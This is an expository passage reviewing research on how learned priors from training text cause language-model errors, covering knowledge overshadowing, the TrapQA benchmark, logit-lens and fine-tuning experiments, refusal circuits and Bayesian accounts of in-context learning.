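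Between 20% and 40% of the wrong answers appeared alongside the subject more often than the correct answer did. For example, a model might name a film's producer instead of its director. For films and songs, models were also more confident in a wrong answer if it often appeared with the subject. This link was no weaker in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 than in the 7-billion-parameter version. For birthplaces, the link mostly disappeared, perhaps because players and cities rarely appear together.

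### Frequent facts that crowd out rare ones

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), describes errors in which a model ignores part of the question. When asked for a famous singer in North Korea, one model answered "Kim Jong Un". The rest of the prompt, "a famous ... in North Korea", strongly suggests the country's leader, and the word "singer" did not outweigh it. Zhang and colleagues call this knowledge overshadowing and describe it as a shift from P(answer | whole prompt) towards P(answer | common part of the prompt). The second probability is the prior that researchers used in the experiments with altered problems.

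To control the frequencies, they trained models from scratch on made-up statements. Many statements combined a shared phrase with different distinguishing words and had the same ending. A smaller number used the same phrase but had another ending. All the statements counted as true, so false training data could not cause the errors. The researchers varied the ratio of common to rare statements, *P*, from 2 to 100 and measured how often models gave the common ending to a prompt that required the rare one. They divided this by the models' accuracy on the common statements. The result followed

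*R* = α log(*P*/*P*₀)

where α and *P*₀ are constants. Each time the ratio doubled, the error rate rose by the same amount.

Bayes' rule gives a similar curve. Suppose, for illustration, that the distinguishing word favours the rare ending by 20 to 1. The model then gives the common ending a probability of *P*/(*P* + 20), which is 9% at a ratio of 2, 33% at 10, 71% at 50 and 83% at 100. Plotted against the logarithm of *P*, this curve is nearly straight in the middle and flattens at both ends. The law therefore fits the as-if reading, but many other curves would look almost straight over the same range.

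Overshadowing also increased when the shared phrase was longer relative to the distinguishing words, and when the model was larger. The effect of size is unexpected on the Bayesian account, because a larger model should be better at using the distinguishing word. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress information more and so lose rare distinctions. However, the datasets were small and artificial, and Kandpal and colleagues found that larger models recalled more rare facts after training on ordinary text.

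The law also predicted error rates in models fine-tuned on more natural statements, with an average relative error of 8%. Evidence from ordinary training text is more limited. In OLMo, an open model with a public training corpus, frequent facts tended to overshadow rarer ones. For commercial models, Zhang and colleagues give only individual examples. In one, they asked GPT-4o how likely a cat that was already dead when put in Schrödinger's box was to be alive when the box was opened, and its answer was 0%. When they described the box at greater length, its answer was 50%, the familiar answer for a cat that was alive at the start.

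They also tried to remove the bias when the model chooses its answer. Their method hides a word *w* from the prompt, measures how probable each answer *y* is without it, and subtracts the logarithm of that probability from the original score. Writing *X* for the full prompt and *X*′ for the prompt without *w*, Bayes' rule gives

log P(*y* | *X*) − log P(*y* | *X*′) = log P(*w* | *y*, *X*′) − log P(*w* | *X*′)

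The last term is the same for every answer, so the subtraction removes the prior and ranks the answers by how well they fit the hidden word.

On a test that asks for proverbs with unusual endings, the method raised the accuracy of a small Llama 2 model from 29% to 42%. On questions where the supplied text contradicts what the model has learned, accuracy rose from 9% to 27%. These improvements suggest that the prior caused some of the errors, but most of the answers were still wrong. The tests focus on cases where the familiar answer is wrong, and removing the prior could discard useful information on ordinary questions.

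Popularity appears to matter less for facts that a model has already learned. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (2024) sorted 200 errors on such facts by type and found no significant correlation between the type of error and the subject's popularity on Wikipedia. Lower popularity was only weakly associated with more failures to extract the fact.

### A theorem about cues and tasks

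In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical explanation for errors on facts that a model knows. In their model, a prompt contains cues, and each cue suggests a task. In the car-wash question, the distance of 50 metres is a cue for choosing a convenient way to travel, and the car wash is a cue for working out what the errand requires. The language model does not settle on one interpretation. It combines the answers from all of them, weighted by how probable each pair of cue and task is:

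P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(cue, task | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, cue, task)

The sum runs over all pairs. Before the prompt is taken into account, the weight of a pair is its frequency in the training text. Hu and colleagues then consider only two pairs, one that leads to the correct answer and a more frequent one, the shortcut, that leads to a wrong answer. Their theorem states that, approximately,

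P(wrong) / P(correct) ≥ (frequency of shortcut pair / frequency of correct pair) × (*c*ₛ / *c*ᵣ) ≥ 1

Here *c*ₛ is the probability of the wrong answer if the model follows the shortcut, and *c*ᵣ is the probability of the right answer if it follows the correct pair. The theorem assumes that *c*ₛ is at least as large as *c*ᵣ. If the shortcut is ten times as frequent as the correct pair and both probabilities are 0.9, the odds are 10 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer.

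Bayes' rule would normally include a likelihood for each pair. If the words "car wash" were 50 times more likely under the correct pair, the odds would become 5 to 1 in favour of the right answer. The theorem leaves this factor out by assuming that once the prompt has narrowed the choice to two cues and two tasks, nothing else in the prompt shifts the balance between the pairs. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, because Hu and colleagues define the shortcut as the more frequent pair. If the evidence cannot change the balance, the wrong answer is more probable however small its advantage in frequency.

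They acknowledge that the assumption does not always hold. They expect it to apply when the two cues rarely appeared together in training, so that the model never learned which one matters more. They also give a more general version in which the prompt can multiply the weight of each pair by a factor between 1/*B* and *B*. The evidence can then favour the correct pair by at most *B*² to 1. If *B* is 3, the shortcut wins whenever it is more than nine times as frequent, provided that *c*ₛ is again at least as large as *c*ᵣ. This version restores the usual trade-off between prior and evidence, but it cannot predict which questions a model will get wrong unless *B* is measured.

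A second theorem gives a minimum distance between such a model and an ideal predictor. If the model prefers the wrong answer by 0.3 and the ideal predictor prefers the right one by 0.85, their probability distributions differ by at least (0.3 + 0.85)/2 = 0.575 on a scale from 0 to 1. This minimum holds whatever caused the model's preference, so the theorem does not support the explanation based on frequency.

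### Everyday constraints

Hu and colleagues tested their account with a benchmark, TrapQA. One part contains 500 everyday questions, each with two possible answers. In one question, a mechanic wants to watch a tractor's drive belt under load, and the owner has to decide whether to bring the tractor or walk over without it. To find tempting wrong answers, the researchers started from a large collection of words that people associate with each other. GPT wrote the questions and Claude checked them.

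Gemini 3.1 Pro got 3.6% of the questions wrong, GPT-5.2 got 8.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 16.2%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning got 36.4%. The models tended to miss the same questions. DeepSeek missed 182, and 211 were missed by at least one model, so at least 52 of Claude's 81 errors were on questions that DeepSeek also missed. If the two models' errors were unrelated, they would be expected to share about 29. The overlap could be due to the models taking the same shortcuts, or to some questions being harder or less clear than others.

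Unlike CORE-100, the test has no matching questions in which the tempting answer is correct, so a model that always chose the more careful option would also score well. Hu and colleagues used the word associations only to write the questions. They did not test whether stronger associations led to more errors, which would have tested their theory more directly.

### Pairs of similar scientists

The other part of TrapQA contains 2,925 questions about pairs of scientists. Hu and colleagues collected profiles of 9,090 scientists, removed the names and used a language model's numerical representations of the text to find the most similar pairs. Gemini then wrote a description that broadly fitted both scientists in a pair and added a fact that ruled out one of them. One question describes a theoretical physicist and mathematician who gave a prestigious lecture and was a foreign member of the Royal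 Society, but never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The options are Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and the answer is Witten.

The models answered each question once with only the two names and once with both profiles. In separate conversations, they answered a yes-or-no question about the decisive fact for each scientist, such as whether Einstein won the prize and whether Witten did. None of the models could search the web.

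| Model and setting | Errors with names only | Errors with profiles | Errors with names only, when both facts were known | Share of names-only errors where both facts were known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.90% | 0.17% | 18.99% | 60.66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.22% | 0% | 2.62% | 36.26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no reasoning | 37.23% | 3.38% | 34.46% | 55.10% |
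| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 10.56% | 0% | 6.04% | 45.31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.50% | 0% | 2.01% | 78.08% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.15% | 0% | 2.59% | 80.43% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.76% | 0% | 7.91% | 57.56% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.26% | 0% | 6.25% | 53.00% |

In 36% to 80% of the errors, the model had answered both factual questions correctly. A model that guesses will get two yes-or-no questions right a quarter of the time, so some of these cases may be luck. But the percentages are large, especially for models that knew most of the facts, so missing knowledge cannot explain all of the errors.

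The errors almost disappeared when the prompt included the profiles. The decisive sentence was the same in both versions, so trouble with the word "never" alone cannot explain the errors. The models could apply the fact when it was in the prompt, but often did not retrieve or use it when the prompt gave only the names.

More thinking greatly reduced the errors of Claude and DeepSeek but helped GPT-5.2 only a little. Gemini made slightly more errors with high thinking than with low. Its low error rates are hard to compare with those of the other models because it helped write the questions. The uneven results suggest that models do not always use their chain of thought to write down the decisive fact before choosing an answer.

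On 1,500 similar questions about subjects other than scientists, GPT-5.2 got 7.2% wrong for athletes, 9.6% for musicians and 17.4% for buildings.

### The more famous scientist

If models favoured names that are common in text, they should make more errors when the wrong scientist is the more famous one. Hu and colleagues tested this with a fame score based on the length of each scientist's Wikipedia page, its number of views from 2020 to 2025 and its number of external links. The wrong scientist was more famous in 61.3% of the questions. The results were the opposite of what a simple preference for famous names predicts:

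| Model and setting | Errors when the wrong scientist was not more famous | Errors when the wrong scientist was more famous |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 34.2% | 17.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 8.8% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no reasoning | 41.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 13.2% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 4.2% | 2.5% |
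| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 15.4% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 13.5% | 8.2% |

All eight settings had fewer errors when the wrong scientist was more famous, and also when at least one of the two scientists was among the most famous 1%. For GPT-5.2 with high thinking, the error rate fell from 10.9% to 5.1%.

Fame could affect both the prior and the likelihood in Bayes' rule. A famous name is more common in text, which should raise its prior. But the training text also contains more about a famous scientist, so a model is more likely to have learned the fact that rules that scientist out. For example, almost everyone who writes about Einstein's career mentions his Nobel Prize. If this extra knowledge matters more than the higher prior, errors will be less common when the wrong scientist is famous, even if the model has some preference for famous names.

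Another result from Hu and colleagues makes such a hidden preference less likely. When a model answers exactly one of the two factual questions correctly, its answers imply that both scientists won the prize or that neither did. Those answers give it no basis for choosing between the scientists, so a prior should have its greatest influence in these cases. But the models chose the more famous scientist only 45% to 50% of the time, and the share was significantly below half for Claude with low thinking and DeepSeek without reasoning.

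This is some of the clearest evidence against a simple version of the learned-prior hypothesis, in which models favour whichever answer appears more often in text. Wikipedia statistics only roughly measure how often a name appears in training data, but they would have to be very inaccurate to hide a strong preference in all eight settings.

Hu and colleagues reply that the models are biased toward specific associations between a person and an award, institution, post or field, not toward fame in general. Mentioning the Nobel Prize in Physics may trigger an association with Einstein even in a sentence saying that the person never won it. All eight settings failed on the same ten questions, most of which were about where someone had studied or which award they had won. Earlier studies also make the reply plausible. Kandpal and colleagues found that the frequency of a single name predicts little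 when the subject and answer rarely appear together, and Ni and colleagues found that appearing together was the best predictor of accuracy.

The cases where a model got only one of the two facts right also provide some support. In every setting, models erred more often when they had missed the fact that rules out the wrong scientist than when they had missed the fact about the right one. The error rates were 46% and 32% for GPT-5.2 with high thinking, but only 29% and 27% for Claude with high thinking.

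But Hu and colleagues did not count how often any scientist appears with any award or institution, and they acknowledge that they could not measure the relevant training frequencies. Without those counts, they can attribute any error to a strong association after the fact. This explanation also has the same problem as the one based on fame. Seeing a scientist's name with a prize more often should make a mention of the prize suggest that scientist more strongly, but it should also help the model learn that the scientist won the prize and is therefore the wrong answer.

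An open model with public training text would allow a better test. Researchers could count how often each scientist appears with the decisive attribute in that text. They could then check whether stronger associations lead to more errors on questions where the model can state both facts. If stronger associations did not lead to more errors, the specific version of the prior would fail in the same way as the general one.

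## Measurements and interventions inside the network

Open models also let researchers inspect and change a network's intermediate results. If a learned prior biases the answers, researchers may be able to find where it enters the computation and weaken it. Zhang and colleagues, who recorded the "infield" error, tried this on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They chose it because its parameters are public and it solves enough of the problems for its errors to show a pattern.

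The experiments used three tasks in which a prior should matter: counting up to 100 identical letters, decoding words from a shift cipher, and forming acronyms. A prior should matter little in the two control tasks, which were multiplying two three-digit numbers and writing a letter a given number of times. The correct answers to the control tasks are strings such as "368328" or "c c c c c c c", which are all so rare in text that a learned prior should barely favor one over another.

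On the counting task, Llama 3 did well when the right answer was a multiple of ten and scored 0% on most other lengths. It never gave most of the numbers from 1 to 100 as an answer, although each length came up equally often.

Llama 3 had already decoded every letter when it made the "infield" error, which is a reason to look for the correct answer inside the network. Its first token, "in", was common but not yet wrong, because "fidel" could still have followed. The model then added "field", moving towards common text a second time.

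### A provisional answer from each layer

A transformer processes text in a series of layers, 32 in this model. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called a vector, and every layer adds something to it. After the last layer, the network rescales the vector and multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The *logit lens* applies this final step to an earlier layer:

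scores after layer *l* = *W* × Norm(*h*ₗ)

Here *h*ₗ is the vector after layer *l*, Norm is the rescaling, and *W* is the matrix that the network normally uses only at the end. The result is roughly the output the model would produce if it stopped at that layer.

Zhang and colleagues compared these provisional scores with the model's prior, which they measured by prompting it to guess the answer without the encoded word. For each cipher question and layer, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores, using the first tokens of thousands of English words. A positive correlation means that tokens with high prior scores also tended to rank high at that layer when the prompt included the encoded word.

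Most layers showed a significant positive correlation on either nearly all the questions or almost none. The other two tasks gave similar results. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the prior is present only at certain layers, so it might be possible to separate it from the model's knowledge of the right answer.

The all-or-none pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because it could appear even if no layer had a special role in storing the prior. With 10,000 independent scores, a correlation of only 0.02 would count as significant, so the number of questions that pass the test is a poor measure of the prior's strength. The questions also have nearly identical prompts, and their scores at any one layer probably share a large component. If that component resembles the prior even slightly, almost every question will pass, and if it doesn't, almost none will.

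The logit lens is also unreliable in early layers, which may represent information in a different form from the last one. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used an alternative called the tuned lens, which first passes each layer's vector through a linear transformation trained to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final prediction. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens in English Wikipedia, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Later layers changed about 80% of these early predictions. Results for Llama 3 8B were similar. The logit lens instead showed mostly rare tokens in the early layers. If a layer appears unrelated to the prior under the logit lens, the lens may therefore be failing to decode it.

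The tuned-lens results look like Bayesian updating, with common words first and evidence from the context added later, but the early guesses may reflect missing information instead of a stored prior. If a layer contains little information about the next token, a tuned lens can do no better than predict frequent tokens. Gupta and colleagues partly answered this objection by retraining the lens with the weight of the word "the" cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common early prediction. The ten most frequent tokens are mostly words like articles and prepositions, so a preference for them does not explain why a model would favour "infield" over "infidel".

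### A request and some extra training

Zhang and colleagues next tried to reduce the prior's influence in two ways. The simpler was to add "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the end of the prompt. The other was to fine-tune either the whole model or a single layer with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones. For single-layer fine-tuning, they report the layer that worked best.

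| Version of Llama 3 | Counting | Shift cipher | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.5% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| Told not to rely on prior knowledge | 49.2% | 34.5% | 46.3% |
| Whole model fine-tuned | 37.5% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Best single layer fine-tuned | 72.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The added sentence contains no information about the answer, so the large gains in counting and acronyms show that the original model could do these tasks better than its scores suggested, but not that it followed the instruction by reducing the influence of a prior. Zhang and colleagues did not compare their instruction with a neutral one, and McCoy and colleagues had found that adding a sentence with almost no content raised accuracy on linear functions. On the cipher task, which produced "infield", the gain was small enough to be due to chance.

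Fine-tuning had a much larger effect on ciphers. Zhang and colleagues split the data so that no answer token in the test appeared in the training examples, so the model could not simply memorise answers. For example, if no training list has 43 letters, the model cannot learn to output "43" in response to some accidental feature of 43-letter lists. If it then counts 43 letters correctly, it must already have had some usable representation of that length and the corresponding number.

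Zhang and colleagues also tried to read the answers directly with probes. A probe is a small model trained to predict something, such as the number of letters in a list, from the vector at one layer. The probes did well when the researchers split the questions at random between training and testing. When the test answers were absent from training, accuracy fell to 0%. They conclude that the probes had succeeded on the random split by memorising.

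The probe's design helps explain this failure. A probe for counting has a separate output for each possible number. If "43" is never the right answer in training, every training example lowers that output, and the probe will tend not to output "43" even if the vector clearly encodes the count. For the word tasks, the probe was connected to Llama 3's own output layer, which can produce words that are new to the probe, but training still rewarded only the words in the training set. The failure is therefore not evidence that the model lacks the information.

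### Removing a prior or teaching a task

Fine-tuning might have taught Llama 3 to do the tasks better instead of removing a prior. The model went through its 2,000 to 8,000 training examples 50 times, which makes 100,000 to 400,000 examples counting repeats. Keeping the test answers out of training rules out memorised answers, but the model could still have learned a new procedure, such as taking the first letter of each word, which would let it form acronyms it has never seen.

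The first of Zhang and colleagues' two replies is that fine-tuning helped much less on the control tasks. If it merely taught tasks, they argue, it should also have improved multiplication and letter-writing. But some tasks are easier to learn than others. Multiplying three-digit numbers takes several steps of arithmetic, while forming an acronym only requires copying initial letters. A better control would be a task as easy to learn as acronyms, but whose answers are all about equally probable.

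Their second reply is that the fine-tuned model no longer did better on round numbers. Its counting accuracy fell gradually as the lists got longer, as one would expect if the remaining errors came from the difficulty of counting. This is good evidence that the prior had lost its influence on the answers, but it does not show that the prior itself had weakened, because better evidence about the count would have the same effect.

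Suppose, using invented numbers, that the original model's prior favours "30" over "29" by 10 to 1, and that its count of a 29-letter list favours "29" by 5 to 1. The combined odds are 2 to 1 for the wrong answer. Fine-tuning could change the odds to 5 to 1 for "29" either by removing the prior or by improving the count until it favours "29" by 50 to 1 while leaving the prior alone. Both changes would have the same effect on accuracy. Asking the fine-tuned model to guess before it sees the list could distinguish them, because only a change in the prior should alter those guesses. Zhang and colleagues do not report such a test.

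### Correct counts behind wrong answers

Other studies of counting support the idea that a model can contain the right answer and still give a wrong one. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how often a letter appears in a word. The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and the models did little better than chance. Yet probes could recover the count from the vector at the word's last token with more than 80% accuracy in most layers. The probes were tested on new words but only on counts they had seen in training, so they did not face the problem that made Zhang and colleagues' probes fail.

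In Qwen2.5-3B, probe accuracy was lower at the end of the prompt, where the model must answer, so some of the information had been lost by then. The last layers then favoured a simple default. This model nearly always answered "1", and its final layer raised the probability of that answer by about 30%. A prior could explain this, since "1" is a common number and most letters that appear in a word appear only once. It does not explain the Llama models, which spread their answers almost evenly over the three numbers. Datta and colleagues also measured this late shift only on questions that the models got wrong. On those questions the wrong answer must be ahead by the last layer, so the measurement only adds how late this happens.

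In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) gave five small models a list that repeated the word "apple" ten times. Two Qwen models counted correctly, two other models answered "8", and one answered "14". A preference for common numbers should have helped here, since 10 is a round number.

Venkatesh's probes predicted the count as a quantity on a scale, so they could handle a length missing from their training data. Their predictions were almost perfect in most layers of the smaller Llama model, even though the model itself gave the wrong answer. But the prompts differed only in how often they repeated the word, so the probes may have been predicting from the length of the prompt, which the model may not have been able to use as a count.

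In the three models that failed, the wrong answer appeared about 85% to 93% of the way through the network. It came from a block that processes each token's vector separately, after attention has gathered information from the other tokens. When Venkatesh disabled this block in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, some wrong answers changed, but none became right. In the 3-billion-parameter version, disabling the block moved the scores towards the right answer at every length tested, though the model still answered "14" or "11" for ten words.

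The format of the list also mattered. The larger Llama model counted ten apples correctly when commas separated the words, and the smaller one correctly counted lists of repeated ones or zeros. Venkatesh calls the wrong answers learned priors, meaning default outputs that a particular format triggers, rather than preferences for answers that are common in text. The experiments therefore support the claim that models can fail to use information they have, but they do not show that a text prior is always the reason.

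### A direction for context and a direction for common words

Fine-tuning can change many things at once, so Zhang and colleagues also tried two narrower interventions. Each altered the network's vectors along a single direction, but neither worked reliably.

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) gave models a false statement, such as that the capital of France is London, and then asked for the capital of France. They instructed the model either to follow the statement and answer "London" or to ignore it and answer "Paris". They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on this task and ran it on pairs of prompts that differed only in the instruction. Copying the attention output in layers 12 to 16 from one prompt to the other was enough to switch the answer.

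They then looked for one direction, *u*, that carried the choice at layer 16. To steer the model, they replaced the part of the vector *h* that lies along *u* with a value of their own, *c*:

new *h* = *h* − (*u* · *h*)*u* + *cu*

The term *u* · *h* is how far the original vector extends along *u*, which has length 1. Without any written instruction, setting *c* to 6 made the model follow the context, and setting it to −6 made it use stored knowledge. Minder and colleagues counted a question as correct only if the model gave the right answer in both settings. Steering scored 83%, compared with 95% for written instructions. Steering along the same direction scored 73% in the version of the model without fine-tuning, and the researchers found similar directions in Gemma 2 and Mistral. Versions of Llama 3.1 that separated the two instructions more clearly along this direction also did better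 on the task, which suggests that the models use the direction even without steering.

Zhang and colleagues expected that steering Llama 3 towards the context would weaken its preference for common answers. Instead, accuracy fell to 9.5% for counting and 3.9% for acronyms. This may be because the two studies use the word "prior" differently. Minder and colleagues use it to mean a stored fact that competes with a statement in the prompt. They found that models followed the context best when they could copy the answer from it, as with "London". A list of 23 letters does not contain the number 23, and the model has no stored fact about that list to ignore.

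The second intervention targeted word frequency directly. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied neurons, the individual units of a network. In the last layer of several small models, they found neurons that raise or lower the score of every token in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. Suppose that such a neuron adds *a* × log *f* to a token's score, where *f* is the token's frequency and *a* is the strength of the effect. The odds between two tokens then change by a factor of

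(*f*₁ / *f*₂)ᵃ

If the first token is 10,000 times as frequent as the second and *a* is 0.25, the odds shift tenfold towards the first. This has the same form as a prior in Bayes' rule, because it adds a fixed preference for common tokens to the log-odds regardless of the evidence.

Stolfo and colleagues also found that when the model Pythia 410M was less certain, its predictions came closer to the overall frequencies of tokens. A learned prior should have this effect. But one neuron they examined closely lowered the scores of common tokens and raised those of rare ones. This still brought the predictions closer to the true frequencies, because the model otherwise predicted common tokens too often. That excess fits the learned-prior hypothesis, and it also means that switching off a frequency neuron can strengthen the preference for common words.

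Zhang and colleagues removed the whole frequency direction from Llama 3's final layer, using token counts from C4. Accuracy on counting rose from 11.5% to 19.8%, as expected if the model had relied too much on common tokens, but accuracy on acronyms fell from 12.8% to 6.7%. They describe the method as a failure and suggest that the network represents the prior in a more complex way than as a single direction. Alternatively, they may have removed the wrong prior. A token's frequency in general text is a poor guide to how likely it is to start an acronym after the model has read a request for capital letters without spaces.

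### Circuits for answering or declining

A model with little evidence for any answer can also decline to give one. Researchers have looked for circuits, or groups of connected components, that determine whether it answers or declines. Anthropic found that Claude declines by default. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers identified features (patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts) that promote declining and are active whenever a user asks something. Features for familiar names suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model said it could not find a sports figure of that name, but for Michael Jordan it answered "basketball". When the researchers activated the features for familiar names in the Batkin question, the model named a sport at random.

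This arrangement can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. Features for familiar names were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them, the model declined to answer.

In Bayesian terms, the model has a prior in favour of declining, which a familiar name can outweigh. But this prior concerns whether to answer, and it comes largely from post-training. When the same model was given a sentence about Batkin's sport outside a conversation format, it continued with "pickleball". The circuit therefore helps explain when a model guesses, while a text prior may influence what it guesses. The Karpathy error fits both, since a well-known title in the right field is a likely continuation.

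*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety share a commitment to decline, and that features specific to each reason emerge sharply only in the final layers. This suggests that refusal is a general way of responding that models learn, rather than a direct result of how probable each answer is as text.

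The evidence for individual features is weaker. In 2025, Javier Ferrando and co-authors identified one feature for known names and one for unknown names in Gemma 2 2B. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, confirmed that strongly activating the unknown-name feature makes the model decline to answer more often, raising the rate from 33% to 79% on questions about unfamiliar subjects. But that activation was far above the values the feature takes on ordinary questions. Setting it to a high value within its normal range raised the rate by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

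Che and Li also paired questions about known and unknown subjects and copied a feature's value from the unknown one to the known one. This reproduced 12% of the normal difference in declining to answer for the unknown-name feature and 5% for the known-name feature. Neither effect was statistically distinguishable from zero. Broader directions, calculated from the average difference between known and unknown subjects, gave mixed results. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the value from the unknown subject to the known one reproduced 89% of the difference, but copying it the other way removed only 7%. The direction can evidently make the model decline, but the model does not depend on it, perhaps because other parts of the network carry the same information.

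Another of their experiments tested the effect of familiarity by asking Gemma about the same subject under a common name and a rare one, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation "BFP4F". Accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher with the common name. Replacing the whole vector at the end of the rare name with the one from the common name recovered nearly all of this gain, but copying only the known-name feature recovered none. The advantage of a common name is therefore present in that vector but does not come from the known-name feature.

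## Tests of whether models follow the rules of Bayesian inference

In the strict sense, a model that does Bayesian inference has a prior over hidden facts, such as which task a prompt sets or how biased a coin is, and updates it by Bayes' rule as it reads. Researchers can test this without looking inside the network, because the rules of probability require some of such a model's predictions to agree with others.

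### Hidden tasks in the training text

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) presents the best-known theory behind the strict reading. It treats training text as a mixture of documents, each generated from a hidden concept such as "short biography". To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the words so far. In the prompt "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was", the examples are evidence about the concept, and GPT-3 continues with "Polish". A Stanford AI Lab blog post describes this as "locating" a concept that the model already learned in training.

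A Bayesian predictor does not have to settle on one concept. It averages over all of them:

P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

The last factor is the posterior probability of each concept after the prompt. Hu and colleagues' theorem about cues and tasks starts from a similar sum.

Suppose that the training text contains lists of countries with their capitals and lists of countries with their largest cities, and that lists of capitals are nine times as common. Suppose also that each list gives the right city with a probability of 0.9 and the other city with a probability of 0.1. A user who wants largest cities writes "Turkey: Istanbul, Brazil: São Paulo, Canada:". Each example is nine times as probable in a list of largest cities, so the prediction changes as follows:

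| Examples before "Canada:" | Probability that the list is of largest cities | Probability of "Toronto" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 18% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 82% |
| 3 | 99% | 89% |

After one example, the prior in favour of capitals still makes "Ottawa" as probable as "Toronto".

Xie and colleagues prove that the prediction becomes as accurate as possible as the number of examples grows, provided that the examples distinguish the right concept clearly enough. The condition is needed because prompts jump between examples in ways that ordinary text does not, such as from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" in a list of biographical facts, and these jumps can mislead a model about the concept. The proof assumes that the model fits its training text perfectly and that the training text included the prompt's concept.

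The theory was tested on small networks trained on an artificial language with five hidden concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. Consistent with the theory, the networks did not learn from examples when the training text had only one concept or when the prompt used a concept missing from training.

Accuracy also varied by 10 to 40 percentage points between orderings of the same four examples. Even a perfect Bayesian predictor could be sensitive to order here, because each word in the artificial language depends on earlier ones, so this result does not refute the theory. A clearer test would need data whose order carries no information.

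### How quickly a prior gives way

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Dalal and Misra (2024) describe all text generation as Bayesian updating. They imagine a table with a row for every possible prompt and a column for every token, where each row gives the probabilities of the next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and prompts of 8,000 tokens, the table would have 50,000⁸⁰⁰⁰ rows, so a model can only approximate it. In their account, the rows learned in training provide the prior, and the prompt provides new evidence.

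Their simplest example concerns a label that a model expects, A, and a replacement, B, such as "foo" in place of "positive". They describe the prior by two numbers, α and β, which act like earlier sightings of A and B. After *n* examples that use B, the probability of A is

α / (α + β + *n*)

Two priors can start from the same probability and give way at very different speeds:

| Examples that use B | Probability of A, with α = 0.3 and β = 0.01 | Probability of A, with α = 3 and β = 0.1 |
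|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| 1 | 22.9% | 73.2% |
| 2 | 13.0% | 58.8% |
| 3 | 9.1% | 49.2% |

Knowing how strongly a model initially favours an answer is therefore not enough to predict how far evidence will shift that preference. Dalal and Misra use this to explain why larger models adapt to changed labels more easily. They suggest that larger models spread their training over more labels, which makes α + β smaller for any two labels. But they chose the values of α and β for illustration and did not measure them in a model.

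Dalal and Misra also watched Llama 3 learn a private query language for cricket statistics from a few examples. Its next-token probabilities rose as it saw more examples, as Bayesian updating predicts, but this would happen with almost any system that learns. When they removed the one relevant example, the model translated "losing" as a lost coin toss instead of a lost match. They attribute such hallucinations to the prior from training. But the expression for a lost toss also appeared in another example, so the model may have copied it from the most similar example available.

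### Filling in missing patients

Falck and colleagues derived a stricter test. In their example, a company testing a headache drug gives it to 50 patients and gives ibuprofen to another 50. Halfway through the trial, the company asks a language model to generate data for the remaining patients and uses the results to decide whether to continue.

Since the order of the patients does not matter, their results should be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering is equally probable. For results *Z*₁ to *Z*ₙ and any reordering σ,

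P(*Z*₁, …, *Z*ₙ) = P(*Z*σ(1), …, *Z*σ(n))

The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that, under mild conditions, a predictor that treats an endless sequence as exchangeable behaves as if it had a prior over a hidden quantity, such as a recovery rate, and updated that prior by Bayes' rule after each result.

Exchangeability implies the *martingale property*. Given the results so far, the forecast must be the same for the next patient as for any later one:

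P(*Z*ₙ₊₁ = *z* | *Z*₁, …, *Z*ₙ) = P(*Z*ₙ₊ₖ = *z* | *Z*₁, …, *Z*ₙ)

Suppose that six of eight patients have recovered and that all recovery rates were equally probable at the start. A Bayesian predictor gives the ninth patient a probability of (6 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.7. It can also invent a result for the ninth patient before predicting the tenth. The invented patient recovers with a probability of 0.7, which raises the next forecast to 8/11, and otherwise the forecast falls to 7/11. The average is

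0.7 × 8/11 + 0.3 × 7/11 = 0.7

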